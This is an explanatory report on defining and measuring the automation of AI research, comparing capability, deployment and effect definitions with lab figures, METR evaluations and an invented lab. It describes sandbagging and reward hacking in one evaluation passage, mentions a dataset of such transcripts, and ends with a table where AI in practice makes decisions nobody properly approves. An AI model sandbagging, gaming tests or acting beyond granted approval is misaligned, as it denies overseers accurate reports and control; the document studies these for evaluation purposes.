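# Capability, deployment and effect as definitions of AI research automation

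## AI research, and three ways to say it has been automated

AI research, or AI R&D (research and development), is the scientific and engineering work that improves AI systems. Much of it happens at a few frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Staff at these labs have used AI in their work for several years. At first, engineers pasted in a few lines of code from a chatbot. By 2026, AI agents were carrying out tasks that take a person hours or days. Some observers now describe AI research as automated or nearly automated.

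People who say AI research has been automated may mean that an AI system could do the researchers' work, that a lab has the system do that work in place of staff, or that AI has sped up the improvement of AI. A lab can reach these points months or years apart, and not always in that order.

### The work and its two inputs

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) divides AI research into four stages, adapting a scheme from *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), which reports interviews with AI researchers. Researchers first propose ideas, such as a change to the training method or a guess about why a model behaves oddly, and decide which to test. Next they design an experiment, which mostly means writing and debugging code and assembling data. Then they run it. Running a small test can mean just starting the program, but for a large one they must spread the computation over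 many machines and watch for signs of failure. Last, they analyse the results, which often suggest the next idea.

Most passes through this loop use models much smaller than the ones a lab sells, because small models take less computing power to train and a bad idea therefore wastes less of it. Every so often, the lab applies the changes that did well in small tests to one large training run, which uses a great deal of computing power. The run starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens whatever scored well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, lists solving science problems and writing code among the skills that models acquire at this stage. Monitoring a large run is tricky, and Chan and colleagues say it relies on rules of thumb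 and interventions on the fly.

Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) sort the same work by job in *When AI Builds AI*, which reports the findings of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Research scientists form hypotheses, rank ideas, design experiments and allocate computing power. Research engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and build data sets. The jobs overlap, but the split is useful because AI has moved into them at different speeds. The researchers Owen interviewed in 2024 thought engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas, and that has held up well so far. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that, as of May, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of newly merged code, while people were still much better at choosing goals.

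AI research uses labour and experiment compute. Labour is the time that people, or machines standing in for them, spend thinking, coding and reading results. Experiment compute is the computing power that a lab uses to test ideas, rather than for the large training run or for serving customers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats labour as only one input to better algorithms, since researchers must test their ideas and the tests need compute. Past some point, adding labour without adding chips therefore lengthens the queue of untested ideas. Anthropic says of its own work that writing the code and running the experiment now take almost no human time but still need compute. Waiting is also a constraint because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, it takes a long time to learn whether a new algorithm improved a model at all.

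### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

This work chiefly produces algorithmic progress, which means getting the same performance from less computing power, or more performance from the same amount. Labs also improve models by using more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in the large training run. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gained from better algorithms.

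Say that a lab trained last year's model with 100 units of compute. During the year its researchers find methods that reach the same benchmark score with 50 units, so efficiency has doubled. The lab meanwhile buys more chips and trains this year's model with 300 units. Its effective compute is

300 × 2 = 600 units,

meaning that last year's methods would have needed 600 units to produce a model as good. Effective compute has grown sixfold: a factor of three from chips and a factor of two from ideas.

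These gains multiply, so doubling the pace fits two years of gains into one. If the researchers found improvements twice as fast, efficiency would rise fourfold over the year instead of twofold, and effective compute would rise twelvefold instead of sixfold. At the old pace, a twelvefold rise would have taken about 1.4 years (log 12 ÷ log 6). Algorithmic progress would then have sped up by a factor of 2 and overall progress by a factor of about 1.4, so "progress has doubled" could refer to either.

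The efficiency figure also depends on the measure of performance used. Chan and colleagues propose measuring efficiency at a fixed level of performance on capability tests. Toner and colleagues describe companies that measure it at a fixed training loss, roughly the model's error in predicting text. Kaplan notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a lab whose best new ideas concern reinforcement learning would appear to progress more slowly when measured by loss than by test scores.

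### Three definitions and an invented lab

On a capability definition, AI research counts as automated once a system could do the work under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it. On a deployment definition, it counts as automated once a lab uses a system to do work that staff did or would have done. On an effect definition, it counts as automated once AI has raised the measured pace of AI progress by a stated amount.

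In March, the newest model at Larkfield, an invented lab, passes every work test the lab has. It picks out promising ideas, codes the experiments, runs them and interprets the results as well as the staff do. The researchers go on working as before, because nobody has given the model access to the main codebase, the security team has questions, and running enough copies would take compute away from experiments. In September, Larkfield hands the planning and running of experiments over to the model, and the people who used to do this work check the model's output or move to other jobs. The following June, analysts at the lab compare its latest models with the earlier trend and find that effective compute has been growing twice as fast as before.

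Larkfield automated its research in March by the capability definition, in September by the deployment definition, and in June of the following year by the effect definition. All three dates are consistent with the facts. A forecaster who had predicted automation "by the summer" of the first year could claim success by citing the March tests, and a critic could point out that people were still doing all the work in August.

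Even the June date is doubtful. The analysts found the doubling in June, but the models they measured came out of earlier research, perhaps from the autumn on. A company filing quoted by Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* acknowledges that Anthropic had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. The March date has a similar weakness, since an earlier model might have passed the same tests with better prompting and tools.

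Larkfield could also have handed over the coding in January, before any model could choose ideas well, and seen progress speed up while people still set the direction. Or the analysts might have found no change in pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises this possibility, since a lab may need more automation just to keep up its present rate of progress.

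Each definition needs different evidence. Chan and colleagues propose using test results to indicate whether AI could do the work, staff surveys and time records to indicate how much of it AI does, and gains in compute efficiency to measure progress. Toner and colleagues add that benchmarks can give early warning because capability comes before adoption, while information about use inside companies arrives later but reflects real conditions.

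Published definitions sometimes combine these senses. Toner and colleagues use "automated AI R&D" for any use of AI that accelerates progress in the field, which requires both deployment and an effect. Chan and colleagues mean the use of AI to carry out parts of the research process, which requires only deployment. In one experiment that Toner and colleagues mention, AI coding tools slowed down the people who used them. A lab whose AI tools all had this effect would have automated part of its research under Chan and colleagues' definition, but none of it under Toner and colleagues' definition.

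### What a definition has to specify

A definition in any of the three senses also needs a scope, because a milestone that includes chip manufacturing will be reached much later than one limited to code. Larkfield's tests covered ideas and experiments, but not hiring, buying chips or deciding what the next large model should be for. Toner and colleagues include the design and manufacture of hardware where it contributes to better AI, and Chan and colleagues include research on safety and security.

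A definition also has to specify how much of the work must be automated. Requiring all of it is clear but strict. Any smaller share needs a weighting, such as by hours or by importance to the result. Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's merged code, but that does not mean it did 80% of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic warns that counting lines of code measures quantity over quality.

The standard of comparison also matters. A model may match a lab's typical engineer but not its best one. An effect definition may compare the lab's current pace with last year's or with the pace it would have had without AI. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. A lab could achieve that speedup by buying chips faster, without any help from AI, so an effect definition has to separate AI's contribution from other changes.

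Whether research counts as automated can also depend on how much compute the system may use, what it may cost, and how much human help it may get. In a study Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. Whether the agents did the research depends on whether the definition allows that kind of help.

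Finally, someone has to judge whether a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 said leading indicators pointed to an acceleration of less than a factor of 2, the level at which a threshold in its safety policy applies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had seen the private version of the report, whose figures by its calculation implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it. With numbers this close, a different judge could easily have reached a different verdict from the same data.

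Few definitions specify all of this. The "superhuman coder" in AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, a companion to a scenario of rapid AI progress, comes close. It covers the coding involved in AI research, such as implementing experiments, but not proposing or ranking ideas. Each AI agent must on average finish these coding tasks thirty times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its compute budget. The definition does not specify who decides whether a system has met it. It is a capability definition because it depends only on what the company could run, so a company might satisfy it without deploying any agents.

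### The question in late 2026

These choices matter in practice now because labs publish figures on their own automation and refer to it in their safety policies. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a snapshot of deployment, meaning the share of the company's AI research that AI performs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns effect. According to a summary by Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the project, capabilities at Anthropic improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace had lasted. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

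On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its policy's threshold for a doubling of progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not consider its newest model to have met the threshold, according to the model's documentation, dated the day before. The statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the course of the company's research, but a reader who knew only that Anthropic had a threshold for "automated R&D" could think they contradict each other.

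Governments face the same ambiguity. In a July 2026 letter, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), one of the letter's claims is that the companies are close to fully automating AI research. An official who wanted to verify that claim would first have to decide whether to ask the companies for test results, records of who does the work, or evidence that progress has sped up.

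## What it means that AI could do researchers' work

An official who asked the companies for test results would learn what a system did on one occasion with particular tools, whereas a capability definition concerns what it would do in a lab. The word "could" therefore carries conditions, and a full statement of the claim spells them out:

*Given elicitation E, integration time I, budget B and human help H, the system would complete work W to standard S.*

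Elicitation is the prompting, tools and tuning that bring out what a model can do. Integration time is the time a lab needs to adapt its tools and habits to a new system. The budget covers running the model and any compute used in its experiments. Human help can range from choosing the problem to restarting a crashed run. The work may be a single task or a whole job. The standard sets how good the result must be and how often the system must achieve it.

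Public claims usually specify only some of these. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an automated research intern, its *Research acceleration* (2026) defined the intern as a system that handles well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition specifies most of W and H but gives no price or success rate.

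### How each condition changes the verdict

Suppose the staff of Larkfield want to know whether their model could find a change to the training method that saves 5% of compute. The answer can be yes or no depending on any one of the six conditions, even when the other five are set generously.

| Condition | The model succeeds if | The model fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation (E) | it can run code and read the results | it can only reply in a chat window |
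| Integration time (I) | engineers have three months to connect it to the lab's machines | it must start on the day its training ends |
| Budget (B) | it may spend $50,000 | it may spend $500 |
| Human help (H) | a researcher picks the part of training to work on | it must find the opportunity itself |
| Work (W) | the saving has to appear in a small model | the saving has to hold in the next large model too |
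| Standard (S) | one success in two attempts is enough | it must succeed nine times in ten |

The model is the same in both columns.

Real results also vary with the task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for the agents in its own research. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but only a quarter of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Someone can therefore make AI look nearly ready to do researchers' work, or far from ready, by choosing which of these figures to cite.

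Whether AI can do a task also depends on how its work is scored. In August 2025 METR reported that agents often wrote code that scored well on automatic tests but was not fit for real use, because of its formatting, its quality or its lack of tests. Code can therefore meet the standard of passing the tests without meeting the standard of being acceptable to a colleague.

Human help is easy to overlook because people supply it without thinking. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment that controls for it. Every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. METR randomly assigned each person to one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.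 The experiment cleanly compares the two models as assistants, but it doesn't show how either would have done without human help.

### Four hard cases

A model might be able to do every task in a research project and still be unable to do the project. Say the project has twenty steps, the model gets each one right 95% of the time, and any mistake it fails to notice ruins the result. The model then finishes the project with probability

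0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

If the model notices and repairs half its mistakes, its success rate per step rises from 95% to 97.5%, and its chance of finishing the project rises to about 60%. Whether the model "can do the work" therefore depends on whether W is the list of tasks or the whole project, which also includes checking, keeping track and fitting the pieces together.

How much this gap matters depends on how far long projects can be split into short ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, suspects that many can be. Debugging one failing test is hard to split between people, but a software project that takes many months may consist almost entirely of tasks that take a few weeks each. If so, agents that can reliably complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, since splitting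 a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. For a definition of automated research, it seems safest to name the whole job as W and count the splitting as part of it.

A capability definition also seems to need a budget, because without one it would exclude almost nothing. If Larkfield's model matched a month of a researcher's work only after a million attempts that cost $40 million, it would still qualify with no limit on B. A program that made random changes to the code and kept the good ones would eventually qualify too. The obvious limit is the cost of the people who would otherwise do the work, but this may be too strict, because labs will evidently pay a great deal for speed. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents, which would come to $5.75 million over 250 working days. AI 2027 instead limits its "superhuman coder"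 to a share of the company's compute, which has the advantage of counting the experiments that the agents displace.

The third case is a model that could do the work but deliberately does it badly when asked, which evaluators call sandbagging. If E means ordinary prompting, this model fails. If E includes further training that rewards good work, it may pass. The right setting depends on the reason for asking. A manager planning next month's projects needs to know what work the lab can get out of the model today. Someone worried about what the model might do on its own initiative needs to know what it is able to do, and should set E to include whatever would stop the sandbagging. Evaluators may not have such a method, or may not know that they need one. METR has published MALT, a data set of manually reviewed agent transcripts with natural and prompted examples of sandbagging and of reward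 hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the test to get a score it has not earned. Evaluators can try out their detection methods on these known cases, although a subtler model could behave in ways that the data set doesn't include.

A model may need six months of tooling before it can do anything useful. If I is six months, Larkfield's model could do the work in March, when it finished training. If I is zero, it could do the work only in September, when the tools were ready. Both readings are reasonable. H also depends on what the engineers put into the tools. Software that lets the model start experiments adds no research judgement. But if the engineers spend the six months writing detailed rules about which experiments to run, part of the ability lies in the rules, and H should include the work of writing them.

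### Time horizons and METR's November update

The best-known measure of capability at technical work is the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with a success rate of 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as its length. To elicit what a model can do, METR tries it on a small development set, chooses the software that gives it tools, and fixes failures that have nothing to do with ability. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger test set. Reviewers look for reward hacking and correct the scores, and METR fits a curve to the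 results. In its simplest form the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t)),

where t is the human time for a task, a reflects the model's ability and b is the steepness of the fall in success as tasks get longer. Success is even odds when ln t = a/b, so the 50% horizon is e^(a/b). The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). With b = 1, for example, a model with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of three.

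A horizon of twelve hours refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish much sooner. The human times come from METR's contractors, who start each task without prior context, so their times resemble those of a new hire. A staff researcher who already knew the project would be quicker, so the horizon does not mean that the agent can replace a day and a half of that researcher's work.

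Horizons have grown very fast. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 3 managed four-minute software tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The doubling time fell from about seven months to about four. By then METR was running out of hard enough tasks. Cotra reports that its set had only 19 tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the model's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Small decisions in the analysis had also begun to matter more. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models.

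Judging by two reanalyses, the rise in time horizons looks solid, but their level is less certain, and a milestone such as "a horizon of one working month" depends on the level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes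 to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

METR replaced the exhausted test set in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs, and that these skills are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and tasks that are more open-ended. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that called for judgement. METR had models design new AI evaluations, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical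 arguments.

Measuring whether AI could do researchers' work is difficult partly for practical reasons. To time people on a month-long task, an evaluator must pay several experts for a month each, so times for the longest tasks tend to be estimated rather than measured. Open-ended tasks need expert judges, who are slow and may disagree. An evaluator can automate the scoring only by making the task more clear-cut, which makes it less like researchers' work.

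### Anthropic's tests of research skill

Labs can also test models on pieces of their own research. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

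The result leaves little doubt that AI could do this W, for which people have set the goal and the measure. The speedup depends on how much waste the original code contained, so it does not mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times faster. Anthropic puts more weight on the comparisons between models, and between models and people. But the human comparison covers only one working day, and a person with a month might make the code well over 4 times faster.

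Choosing what to do next is closer to what people mean by research judgement. Anthropic picked out 129 moments from real sessions when a researcher investigating an open-ended problem with Claude took an unproductive detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. It preferred the suggestions of Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, 51% of the time, and those of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64% of the time.

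The person had chosen badly in all of these moments, so 64% does not mean that the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. On a separate set of 127 moments when the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If all research decisions fell into these two groups and both win rates applied to Mythos Preview, it would win more than half the time overall only if people chose badly in more than about 68% of cases (0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) = 0.5 at p ≈ 0.68). With 129 moments, each figure also has a sampling error of around eight percentage points either way. The test supports the claim that newer models choose better than older ones more strongly than the claim that any of them could set the direction of a project.

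Anthropic's most ambitious test was its April 2026 study of agents working on a safety problem, namely whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The starting point, or floor, was the weak supervisor's own performance. The ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Anthropic scored each method by the share of the gap it closed:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

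Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the floor and the ceiling in roughly a week. The agents, which shared their findings with one another, closed 97%. If the floor were 60 points and the ceiling 80, the humans would have scored about 64.6 and the agents 79.4.

The agents did this in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, or some $22 an hour. Fist and colleagues describe the two sides' time budgets as similar, at five to seven days. That is fair in calendar days, but two people working 40 hours each would have put in only 80 hours. The agents did very well by result per week, or perhaps per dollar. Result per hour of work is a different standard, and Anthropic's figures are not enough to tell whether the agents had better ideas or made many more attempts. Anthropic also reports that the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size it sells.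 The agents also had a numerical score, which let them learn quickly from failure.

### Work that is hard to score

All of these tests favour work with a clear measure of success, and so does the models' training, because reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that other fields may not have seen the same speedup. Fist and colleagues likewise say that gains on checkable problems may not transfer to messy ones. In AI research, this doubt applies mainly to deciding which problems deserve a team and judging whether an odd result is a discovery or a bug. Feedback on such decisions can take months and may come only after the lab has tried the idea in a large training run, which is too expensive to repeat just for an evaluation.

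Anthropic has some evidence from less clearly defined work. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic staff gave it reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, the staff still chose the tasks, and another Claude model scored the sessions, counting one as a success if Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for tasks inside the companies with the METR horizons predicted from their models' general benchmark scores. At 80% success, the predicted horizons were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Naam's numbers imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

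The gap is probably real, but 80% is a demanding standard for messy work. If a fifth of the tasks in a sample are too vague for anyone to finish, even a perfect researcher barely reaches 80%, and the 80% horizon becomes very short. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two and a half hours. On the logistic curve, a model can have that horizon and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes if b is about 0.55. Such an agent would be useful to a researcher who checks its work, but it would be a poor replacement for a researcher if nobody checked it.

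### Arguments for and against the capability definition

The main attraction of a capability definition is that an evaluator can apply it before anyone hands over the work. If Larkfield's model can run the lab's research, its managers will want to know this in March, while they can still decide how to supervise it. The verdict also does not depend on whether the lab goes ahead, so a cautious lab and a reckless one with the same model get the same verdict, and a lab cannot postpone the milestone by leaving the model idle. A definition can fix I and B at stated values, such as three months and the cost of the staff concerned, and apply them to every lab. Otherwise the lab's choices could still affect the verdict, because a lab with good tools and plenty of chips needs less time and can make more attempts.

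The objection that nobody can test the conditional completely is harder to answer. There is always another prompt or tool to try, so a failed test shows only that the system did not do the work with the ones the evaluator used. A report of a negative result should therefore state how hard the evaluators tried, and a low score should count for little if they spent only an afternoon on it. A success is more informative, because a model that has done a piece of work to the standard, with no cheating and no more help than H allows, could do that work under those conditions.

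A defender can add that people often rely on untested conditionals. An engineer can certify a bridge for a load that may never cross it because a well-tested theory connects the loads in the trials to the one on the certificate. Nothing comparable connects a model's performance on twelve-hour tasks to its performance on a year of research, and Fithian's results indicate that even human working time is an uneven guide to difficulty for AI. Evaluators can narrow the gap by drawing test tasks at random from a lab's recent projects, which gives them statistical grounds for a conclusion about similar work. They can also make the tests longer and remove more of the human help, but a test in which the system runs a real research programme for months without staff intervening is already a deployment.

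## What it means that a lab uses AI in place of staff

A lab is unlikely to start by handing AI a whole research programme. It starts with small jobs, and people call that deployment too. The word covers four arrangements:

- Tool use: a researcher does the work with AI's help, as when an engineer accepts a suggested line of code.
- Delegation: AI does a whole task and a person checks the result.
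- Substitution: AI does work that the lab would otherwise have hired people to do.
- Unapproved decisions: AI settles something that matters, such as which experiments get the chips, and nobody has to agree to it.

AI clearly takes the place of staff only in substitution and in decisions it makes without staff approval. Delegation is a borderline case. When a researcher delegates an afternoon's debugging to AI, it replaces some of the researcher's hours, but the lab still employs the same people and they are responsible for the same results. A deployment definition therefore has to specify whether it counts hours or jobs.

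A lab doesn't have to go through these arrangements in order. Larkfield could let AI restart crashed training runs at night without asking anyone, and still need all its staff. It could also require a person to approve every change even after canceling thirty job openings because agents now do the coding.

### What there is to measure

Chan and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, propose fourteen metrics for the automation of AI research. Two measure capability, one tracks compute efficiency, and four concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage research. The other seven concern deployment. For these, they would survey staff about their use of AI and its role in high-stakes decisions, and record how researchers spend their time. They would also track headcount, how compute is used, compute's share of research spending, and what AI may do without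 approval.

None of the fourteen is a count of AI-written code or of agents' working hours, although Anthropic and OpenAI feature both kinds of figure prominently in their own reports.

### Code

Anthropic can attribute to Claude more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code for May 2026. Its leaders have also given an estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative because the attribution misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes automatically generated code that no person typed. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

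The company also reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as they used to, but it gives two baselines. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* compares current output with 2021–2025, while the body compares lines merged per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 with the 2024 figure. The 2024 baseline is safer to cite. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and rose during 2025, so the five-year average must be higher than the 2024 level. If output in 2025 averaged twice that level, for example, an eightfold rise over 2024 would be about a 6.7-fold rise over 2021–2025.

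Claude's share of merged code and the total volume are not enough to determine how much human work Claude replaced. Suppose an engineer merged 100 lines a day in 2024, nearly all written by hand, and 800 a day in mid-2026. If Claude wrote 80% of the 800, the engineer still wrote 160, more than in 2024, but if Claude wrote 90%, the engineer wrote only 80. Claude may have written lines that engineers would otherwise have written, or it may mostly have added to what they wrote. Some replacement has surely happened, since Anthropic describes its engineers as directing and reviewing rather than typing, and quotes one employee who had written no code for about five months.

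The extra lines are also worth less than the old ones. Anthropic itself thinks the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. One guess, in a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce.

### Whole tasks

By Anthropic's broadest measure of delegation, which covers research as well as code, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on ratings that Claude generates. In one of the company's examples, Claude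 diagnosed a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair, and then asked an engineer to decide whether to put it into use.

The 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks comes from work that OpenAI's researchers delegated to agents, with nobody stepping in. OpenAI's November 2026 report puts that rate at 23% in March, and estimates that the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35% between March and October. The mix of tasks changed over this period, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The company's September report found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. Tasks with such interventions fall somewhere between delegation and tool use.

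### Agents' working time and its cost

Until June 2026, the agents in OpenAI's research organisation ran for fewer hours than its staff worked. By mid-August, OpenAI reports, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday its staff worked. In the November report, the average is 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day, after growing elevenfold. For more than two thirds of researchers, the number of agents running at once peaked at four or more on an average day.

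The 5.7 figure counts the time agents spend working, whether or not they succeed, so it does not mean that each researcher has gained 5.7 colleagues. Ten agents that each spend 48 minutes on the same bug add up to a full workday, even if nine of them fail. OpenAI's September report also counts everyone in the research organisation as a "researcher", including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

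At the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, the median researcher's use of agents cost more than $600 a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a growth rate consistent with these two figures. Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000. That may be close to the revenue OpenAI gives up if it could have sold the same capacity to customers, but it is not what the agents cost to run. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth having, but these figures don't show whether they replace staff, because researchers could be using them for extra work that they would never have hired anyone to do.

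The November report also includes a survey that comes closer to measuring substitution. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%. If a team's output is proportional to its size, someone indifferent to this trade thinks six people with agents can match ten without, or that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Respondents didn't have to give up any staff, so the answer is better evidence of how much they value the agents than of how many people the agents could replace.

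Some usage figures don't count human work. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 99.8% of OpenAI employees' output tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, came from Codex, the company's platform for coding agents. Because the figure compares Codex with ChatGPT, it would be the same if people still did 95% of the company's work by hand. OpenAI also found that median use among its research staff was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. This indicates fast adoption, but without a starting level it doesn't show how much of the work had moved to AI.

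### How researchers spend their time

Time records come closer to what a deployment definition needs, because they also cover the work people do. Chan and colleagues suggest software that sorts a researcher's on-screen activities into categories, some for ordinary research, such as writing code or designing experiments, and others for working with AI, such as prompting it or reviewing its output. If the share of the week that Larkfield's researchers spent writing code fell from 40% to 10%, and the share they spent reviewing AI's code rose from 5% to 35%, AI would almost certainly be doing much of the coding. But the software would miss the thinking a researcher does on the walk home, and a change in the lab's priorities could also change how researchers spend their time.

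OpenAI's November report counts how researchers spend their time as an input to research, along with agent use and its cost relative to human labour. The September report instead sorts the agents' tokens by type of work. Between January and August 2026, agents produced more tokens in every category, with notable increases in technical help and the monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a very small share of the total. Token counts are a poor measure of planning, because a decision to drop a project can fit in one sentence even when the project's code runs to thousands of lines.

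The same report has a little evidence about how staff spend their time. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has absorbed those requests. Several teams that held office hours for troubleshooting saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them so it could work on other improvements. Agents seem to have taken over some of the work these people did, and the people now do other work at the same lab.

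### Headcount and spending

As that case suggests, headcount may not fall even when AI replaces a lot of work. Chan and colleagues count a fall as a sign of automation, but they expect human labour to become more valuable before full automation, because people still do the tasks that limit the pace of the rest. A lab might then hire more people. Headcount can also fall because funding runs out. It is easy to measure, though, since personnel departments already have the figures and outsiders can estimate them from public profiles.

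Compute's share of research spending is

compute costs for research ÷ total research spending × 100.

Suppose Larkfield spends $300 million on compute and $100 million on staff, so that compute makes up 75% of the total. The next year it spends $600 million on compute, with the whole increase going to a larger training run, and compute's share rises to about 86% without any automation. It would help to separate out internal inference, the compute a lab uses to run models for its own staff. If internal inference grows much faster than the compute that serves customers, the reason is probably that staff are using AI more, rather than that the whole company is growing. But neither figure distinguishes useful agents from wasteful ones.

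### What AI may do without approval

A permission list records which actions AI may take and what human approval each one needs. Chan and colleagues warn that the list may differ from practice, because people grant exceptions or approve actions without properly reviewing them. Larkfield's list might compare with practice as follows.

| Action | Written rule | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a crashed training run | AI may act alone | AI acts alone |
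| Merge code into the main codebase | An engineer must approve | The engineer approves within seconds without reading |
| Choose which small experiments run overnight | A team leader must approve | The leader sees the choices the next morning |
| Start the next large training run | The research director must approve | The director and staff review the plan for two days |

On paper AI decides only one of these things, but in practice it decides three.

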